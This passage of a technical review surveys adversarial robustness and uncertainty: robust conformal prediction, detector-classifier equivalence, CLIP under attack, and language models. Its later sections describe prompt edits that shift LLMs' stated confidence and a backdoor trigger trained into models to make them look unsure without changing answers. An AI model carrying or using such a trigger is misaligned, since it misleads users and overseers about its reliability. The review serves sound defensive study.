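Robust conformal prediction asks for a set that still contains the true label after an attack. The ordinary guarantee fails then, because attacked inputs and calibration images are no longer exchangeable. The robust version states that

P(true label is in the set for x + η) ≥ 1 − α, whenever ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The method needs a bound on how far an attacker could have moved each class's score. In the earlier example, an image scored 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.06 for fox and 0.04 for horse, and the set contained every class that scored above 0.15. If an attacker could have lowered the true class's score by up to 0.10, the set must include every class above 0.05, which adds the fox. A looser bound makes the method less useful because the set includes more classes, and eventually all of them.

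#### Networks with a built-in limit

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, get the bound from the network's design. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L · d. Computing the smallest valid L for an ordinary network is intractable, so they constrain the layers during training to make L equal to 1. They then score each class with a sigmoid of its logit divided by a temperature T, and no attack within the budget can move that score by more than

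L · ε / (4T)

With L = 1, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.05, and the set in the example still contains only cat and dog. With ε = 0.04, the limit is 0.10, and the set also includes fox. The method needs almost no more computation than ordinary conformal prediction, whereas competing methods average over many noisy copies of each image or run a formal verifier on the network.

The difference is large on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With ε = 0.02 and α = 10%, the new method gave sets of 111 labels on average. They contained the true label 97.4% of the time, above the required 90%, so the bound was still conservative. CAS, a leading method based on noisy copies, returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which ensures perfect coverage but gives the user no information. It also took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 0.012. CAS was run with only 500 images because it is so slow, but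 the new method did almost as well with 500 (118.5 labels on average) as with 50,000.

A set of 111 labels can still rule out most of the alternatives, though it is a long list for a person to check. The attack budget behind it is a tiny Euclidean distance of 0.02, enough to change 26 colour values by one brightness level each if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacks in the previous section could change every value in an image by several levels. Massena and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't extend to limits on the largest change per pixel. A defender could use a Euclidean ball that contains every change such a limit allows, but for a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the ball needs a radius of 1.7, which is 85 times 0.02.

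Like the ordinary guarantee, this one is an average over images and doesn't stop an attacker from enlarging the sets, as OPSA does.

Massena and colleagues offer an audit of ordinary conformal prediction for users who prefer small sets. On separate evaluation images, they count how often the true label would stay in the set whatever an attacker did within a given budget. After they correct for sampling error, this count gives a lower limit on coverage under attack that holds for all budgets at once, with a probability that the user chooses. They also found a mistake in a similar guarantee published in 2022 and repeated in 2024. Its proof had in effect used the same data to set the threshold and to check it.

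#### Calibrating on attacked images

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, use a method that needs less computation and works with any network. They attack the calibration images before setting the threshold. The attack lowers the scores of the true classes, so the threshold falls and the prediction sets grow. If the test images undergo the same attack at the same strength, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the usual coverage guarantee applies.

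A defender rarely knows how strong the attack will be, so one approach replaces the guarantee with a tolerance band, such as 88% to 92% coverage for a target of 90%. In theory, a stronger attack on the calibration images shifts the range of test attack strengths that keep coverage in the band, but doesn't widen that range. In experiments with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, the range also widened. The theory assumes very small attacks and drops higher-order terms, which may explain the difference.

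They also found that adversarially trained networks produced much smaller sets than conventionally trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. Adversarial training therefore has a practical benefit for uncertainty that doesn't depend on how entropy behaves. Their proof is weaker than the experiment because it assumes that the network spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, while attacks tend to concentrate it on one.

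Qian and Xing used FGSM for the training, calibration and test attacks. An attacker with the same budget can run PGD, which usually lowers the true class's score further, and coverage could then fall below the band. Qian and Xing's method adapts to an attack the defender has already chosen, while Massena and colleagues' bound covers every attack within its much smaller budget. Coverage can also fail when the attack budget doesn't match the one a guarantee assumes. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing attacked an earlier robust method at 8/255 per pixel, and the method, whose guarantee is for Euclidean distance, failed to keep its coverage.

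### What a reliable detector would imply

Many defences leave the classifier as it is and try to detect attacked inputs. Florian Tramèr's 2022 proof, mentioned earlier, shows that detecting these inputs is nearly equivalent to classifying them if computing time doesn't matter, although detection looks easier.

Call a system reliable on an image x at budget ε if it accepts x with the right label, and no change of size ε or less makes it accept a wrong one. It may reject as many altered versions as it likes. From such a system, one can build a classifier that never abstains and resists attacks of size ε/2:

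1. Given a possibly attacked image x′, search every image within ε/2 of it.
2. Stop at any image that the system accepts, and output its label.

Suppose the attacker made x′ by moving x a distance of at most ε/2. The search will find an accepted image, because x itself is in range and the system accepts it. The image it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x, and since the system accepts that image, its label must be right.

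The search is infeasible in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take nine levels, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector, even if nobody could build a practical classifier of the same strength. But the new classifier needs no further training data, so a strong claim about detection implies that the existing data are enough for a classifier far more robust than anyone has trained.

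This gives readers a quick check on published results. If a detector were reliable at 16/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images, there would be a classifier with 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The best network that Ledda and colleagues tested reached 71% at that strength. Such a gap could mean that detection is easier to compute than robust classification, but more often the evaluation has missed an attack.

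The detector with planted patterns that Bryniarski and colleagues broke is an example. Its developers reported that attackers succeeded only 2% of the time. If that had been true and the system had flagged 5% of ordinary images, it should have been reliable on about 93% of them, minus those the network misclassifies without an attack. Tramèr's argument implies that a classifier almost that accurate against perturbations half as large would also have existed.

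Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that accepts an image only if every point within ε/2 of it gets the same label. An unaltered image passes if the classifier is robust there. If an attack then moves that image by up to ε, the midpoint between the two versions is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the attacked image either gets the right label too or fails the check. A more robust classifier therefore gives a better detector, at least in principle, which is a reason to expect progress in detection to depend on progress in adversarial training.

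The evidential results from 2025 and 2026 don't raise this concern. EV-AT's 55% accuracy at 8/255 is well below what larger networks achieve, and its gains over similar methods are a few points. Its results should instead be checked against attacks that target its uncertainty. Pandey and colleagues tested vacuity only against one-step label attacks, so the protection they found with a penalty is the least certain of these results.

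An adaptive test of EV-AT could follow the two-stage pattern that broke the Bayesian networks, first changing the label and then lowering the entropy while checking that the label stays wrong. A separate run could raise the entropy of correct answers, as an ACE attacker would. EV-AT produces its label, entropy and total evidence in one deterministic pass, so the attacker would have exact gradients for all of them. Each step would take about as much compute as in the PGD tests that Sournac and colleagues already ran.

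## Language models and image-text models

The classifiers discussed so far assign a probability to each class on a fixed list, so an attacker knows which numbers to change. Models that work with language have at least four kinds of confidence. These can differ for the same answer, and an attack that changes one may not affect the others.

### Four measures of confidence

An image-text model such as CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, scaled to have length 1. The similarity between a picture v and a caption t is their dot product v·t, which lies between −1 and 1. To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and the model computes

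p(k) = exp(v·tₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / τ)

where τ is a temperature that can be as low as 0.01. The model can therefore sort pictures into classes for which it had no labelled training images, which researchers call zero-shot classification. With similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 and τ = 0.01, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Similarities of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 give the same probabilities, although the picture then matches none of the captions well. CLIP can thus be highly confident in the best of several bad captions.

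A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters (A, B, C) can serve as class probabilities. These can be misleading even without an attack. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models favour certain letters regardless of the options' content. In free text, token probabilities also depend on wording. Even if all of a model's likely answers name Paris as the capital of France, it may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

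Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, but a user can still ask the model to state its confidence, as in "B, 80%". This number is also generated text and need not match the model's internal probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked Llama-3-8B for its answers and confidence on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With the simplest prompt, its average stated confidence was 43.2%. A consistent model would never state less than 50% on a yes-or-no question, because it would then choose the other answer.

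The remaining measure is agreement. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token, and checks whether the answers match. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses five answers per question and puts two in the same group if another model judges that each implies the other. If each answer counts equally, the semantic entropy is zero when all five match and 0.50 nats when four match and one differs.

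Agreement among a model's answers is an unreliable sign of correctness when the model repeats the same mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a mean entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060, and the AUC for telling them apart was only 0.58. The model had learned the misconceptions and produced them consistently, much as ensemble members can share an error. All the answers come from one set of weights, so disagreement among them can't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model has learned little about.

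### Falling entropy in CLIP

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, from everyday photographs to satellite pictures and tissue slides. They used PGD, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack, with 100 steps and a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level per colour value. Average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 3.5%, 4.1% and 0.5% respectively. (Elsewhere the paper gives 5.6% for AutoAttack, but that row matches its results for a different attack at twice the budget, so it is probably a copying error.)

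Predictive entropy also fell on most datasets under all three attacks. As in ordinary classifiers, the likely cause is that the attacks keep raising the loss after the label has changed. CLIP's low temperature probably adds to the effect. With two captions and τ = 0.01, widening the gap between their similarities to the image from zero to 0.05 raises confidence from 50% to 99.3%.

#### Splitting the uncertainty in two

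To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, Lu and colleagues treat CLIP's similarities as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, as in an evidential network:

αₖ = exp( (v·tₖ + 1) / τ′ )

When τ′ equals τ, dividing αₖ by the total α₀ gives exactly CLIP's own probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from this distribution. Epistemic uncertainty, for C classes, is

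C / (α₀ + C)

which falls as the total evidence grows. Lu and colleagues report that attacks distorted both.

The epistemic result is less reliable. With τ′ = 0.01, a similarity of 0.28 gives a parameter above 10⁵⁵, so epistemic uncertainty is practically zero for every image. Lu and colleagues therefore used a temperature of 0.07 for the epistemic part and 0.01 for the aleatoric part. They argued that rescaling changes the size of the values but not their order, which isn't true in general. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to three captions, and another has 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24. At 0.01 the first image has 85 times as much total evidence as the second, but at 0.07 it has less. The measure also gave low epistemic uncertainty for the satellite pictures and tissue slides, although a good measure should have given high values because these images look very unlike the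 photographs that CLIP mostly learned from.

#### The proposed remedy

Their remedy, uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning or UCAT, retrains the part of CLIP that processes images and leaves the part that processes captions unchanged. For each training image it minimises

L(x + η, y) + λ · KL( Dir(α(x + η)) ‖ Dir(α(x)) )

The loss L trains the model to predict the right label for the attacked image. The penalty keeps the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution close to the clean image's, so it limits changes in the total evidence as well as in the probabilities. EV-AT uses a similar penalty for ordinary classifiers.

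Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet with two-step PGD and a budget of 1/255. The table compares UCAT with three earlier fine-tuning methods by average accuracy (%) across the 16 datasets.

| Model | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| TeCoA | 43.8 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| PMG-AFT | 53.7 | 31.6 | 17.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9 | 31.6 | 30.5 |
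| UCAT | 54.2 | 32.2 | 30.6 |

Compared with TeCoA, which uses the loss L alone, adding the penalty raised accuracy by 10 points on clean images but only 2 under AutoAttack. Applying a penalty to the softmax probabilities instead added about 1 point on clean images and less than half a point under AutoAttack. Swapping the two distributions inside the divergence was worse than using no penalty, with 36.7% accuracy on clean images and 24.4% under AutoAttack.

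UCAT's main advantage is therefore that it preserves more of CLIP's ordinary ability, though it still scores 10 points below the original. It also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Under AutoAttack, it correctly classified 2.3% of satellite pictures, compared with 11.4% for TeCoA, and 29.5% of tissue slides, compared with 46.8%. Lu and colleagues explain that CLIP is weak on such images to begin with, so the penalty has little worth preserving.

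The method did better on photographs that contain several objects. On MS-COCO, a collection of such photographs, 45.3% of the original CLIP's top three labels were correct on clean images and 25.2% under an attack at 1/255. With UCAT, trained in a stronger setting, the figures were 41.6% and 36.6%.

UCAT also reduced the fall in entropy. After training at 2/255, it had a lower calibration error under AutoAttack than the earlier methods. But all the attacks in the evaluation, including AutoAttack, were designed to change the label, and a two-stage attack such as PGD+ might still make it give confident wrong answers.

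### Attacks on stated confidence

An attacker who sees only a language model's text can use the model's stated confidence to guide an attack. Obadinma and Zhu built attacks that make small changes to a question and keep those that lower the stated confidence. Some replace words with synonyms, while others add typing errors or swap and remove words. Text has no equivalent of a limit on each pixel, so the formal limit is that the altered question must stay similar in meaning to the original. Another attack uses an automated search to find a series of words that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's question.

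The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from StrategyQA, TruthfulQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On average across the two main models, three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence, one synonym attack lowered stated confidence by 5.8 points and changed 22.2% of the answers that had been correct. Random word edits lowered confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42.0% of the correct answers.

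The attacks targeted only confidence, but they changed the answers far more. The table shows how random word edits affected GPT-3.5 on the medical questions.

| How the model gave its confidence | Average before | Average after | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer, no reasoning | 93.7% | 92.3% | 31.7% |
| After reasoning step by step | 96.6% | 94.8% | 24.0% |
| For each step, then overall | 63.6% | 52.9% | 43.2% |
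| Averaged over several reasoned answers | 97.0% | 94.9% | 34.1% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the newly wrong answers made up about 15% of all the questions. If they began near the average confidence and accounted for the whole 1.8-point fall in average confidence, they would still have averaged about 85%. A system that accepted answers above 80% would then have accepted many of them. A softmax classifier's label has to change once the top class's probability drops low enough, but a language model's answer can change without its stated confidence changing, and vice versa.

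There are two reasons to doubt the study's figures. First, removing or swapping words can change what a question asks, even within the similarity limit, so a different answer may be reasonable. Second, Obadinma and Zhu report that up to 100% of correct answers changed, but one setting with that result was Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA. The published percentages for that setting are consistent with the model getting only 7 of 200 questions right before the attack. That is far worse than guessing, so the program that extracted its answers may have misread them. GPT-3.5's results look more plausible.

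The closest this study comes to testing agreement is a method that takes the most common of several repeated answers and averages the confidence over all of them. This gave GPT-3.5 no clear protection. Random word edits changed 22% to 34% of its correct answers across the three datasets, compared with 19% to 30% for a single reasoned answer. The attacks lowered confidence on more questions with averaging than with a single answer, but some of this may be chance. The average varies slightly each time the model is sampled, so an attacker who tries many edits will sometimes see a drop that the edit didn't cause.

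Obadinma and Zhu conclude that common defences were largely ineffective or counterproductive. Their attacks only lowered confidence, so the results provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could make a model state high confidence in a chosen wrong answer.

### Triggers hidden in the model

Zeng, Jin and colleagues studied a backdoor attack, a kind of poisoning attack, by an attacker who can retrain the model before others use it. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, which in their tests was a short inserted string, a small change of phrasing or a change of writing style. The trigger makes the model look unsure without changing its answer.

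On questions with the trigger, the training loss penalises the divergence between the model's probabilities for the options and a target distribution, here an equal share for each. An ordinary cross-entropy term keeps the top answer the same. With six options, for example, a model could give that answer 18% and each of the others 16.4%, and the entropy would be 1.791 nats, almost the maximum of 1.792.

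They retrained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on a different dataset. They measured how often inserting the trigger string raised the entropy and, separately, how often it enlarged the conformal prediction set. The lower of these two success rates was 100% for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 97.2% for Yi-34B. Any increase counted, however small, so these rates don't show how many answers would have crossed a particular threshold.

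The trigger mostly kept working in new settings. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral-7B but stayed at 100% for the other models. On medical licensing questions, it fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B and stayed high for the others. Defences tested on Mistral-7B did little. The success rate was still 100% after further training on 2,000 clean questions, 98% after filtering out words that made the text less fluent, and 76.8% after deleting the smallest 20% of the weights.

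As with the underconfidence attacks on image classifiers, accuracy stays about the same, so it doesn't reveal the attack. But the attacker intervenes only once, during training, and needs no search for each new input. The attacker can choose any target distribution, and one that put nearly all the probability on the model's existing answer would make the model appear certain instead. Zeng, Jin and colleagues tested only a target that gives every answer equal probability, and only on multiple-choice questions. They say free text is harder to attack this way because researchers haven't agreed on how to define its uncertainty.

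### Which way entropy moves in text

In several language-model studies from 2026, attacks raised entropy, whereas attacks on CLIP lowered it. *Chatter Attack* (2026) studies inputs that make a reasoning model produce needlessly long output. The uncertainty of the 7-billion-parameter model it tested normally falls as the reasoning approaches an answer. *Chatter Attack* found that attacks raised this uncertainty even when the objective had no term targeting entropy.

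*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) added false captions or false reasoning to the prompts of models that reason about images in text. Both raised entropy and lowered the probability of the correct option, but some models ended up closer to "confidently misled" than merely uncertain. Adding a correction to the prompt restored much of the correct option's probability, while entropy stayed above its original level.

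Some defences look for a rise in entropy. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) rejects prompts whose entropy exceeds a threshold chosen for each dataset, assuming that adversarial inputs make the model less certain. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) instead tracks how entropy changes from token to token within a prompt. In one of its examples, the running total crosses the alarm level within the text the attacker added, while a fluency-based detector misses the attack.

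Both defences may fail against longer attacks, as dropout uncertainty did on images. Text attacks make a few discrete edits and often stop at the first success, so high entropy may reflect where the attacks stop more than any property of language models. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that adding one or two tokens to a question was often enough to produce a wrong answer. Its main results measure accuracy, attack success and fluency, but not the models' confidence in their wrong answers.

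### What carries over from image classifiers

Of the findings on ordinary classifiers, the fall in entropy under loss-maximising attacks carries over most directly to CLIP, because CLIP also accepts continuous pixel changes and ends in a softmax. Adversarial training carries over too, with a similar loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The trigger experiments confirm that an attacker can change a language model's uncertainty without changing its answer, but they required access to training. An attacker who can only edit the prompt has a harder task, because text cannot be changed in small continuous steps and a closed model does not provide gradients.

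None of these language-model studies reports an equivalent of ACE's reversed confidence ranking or tests a two-stage attack that first obtains a wrong answer and then raises the model's stated confidence in it. The two main studies of language-model confidence used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may state their confidence differently.

Semantic entropy needs its own test, because editing a question until one sampled answer is wrong will often leave the other answers right, and the disagreement would expose the attack. To avoid this, an attacker would have to get the same wrong answer in most of the samples, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout networks. The TruthfulQA results suggest that the easiest targets would be questions on which a model already tends to repeat a misconception, because its answers agree before anyone edits the prompt.
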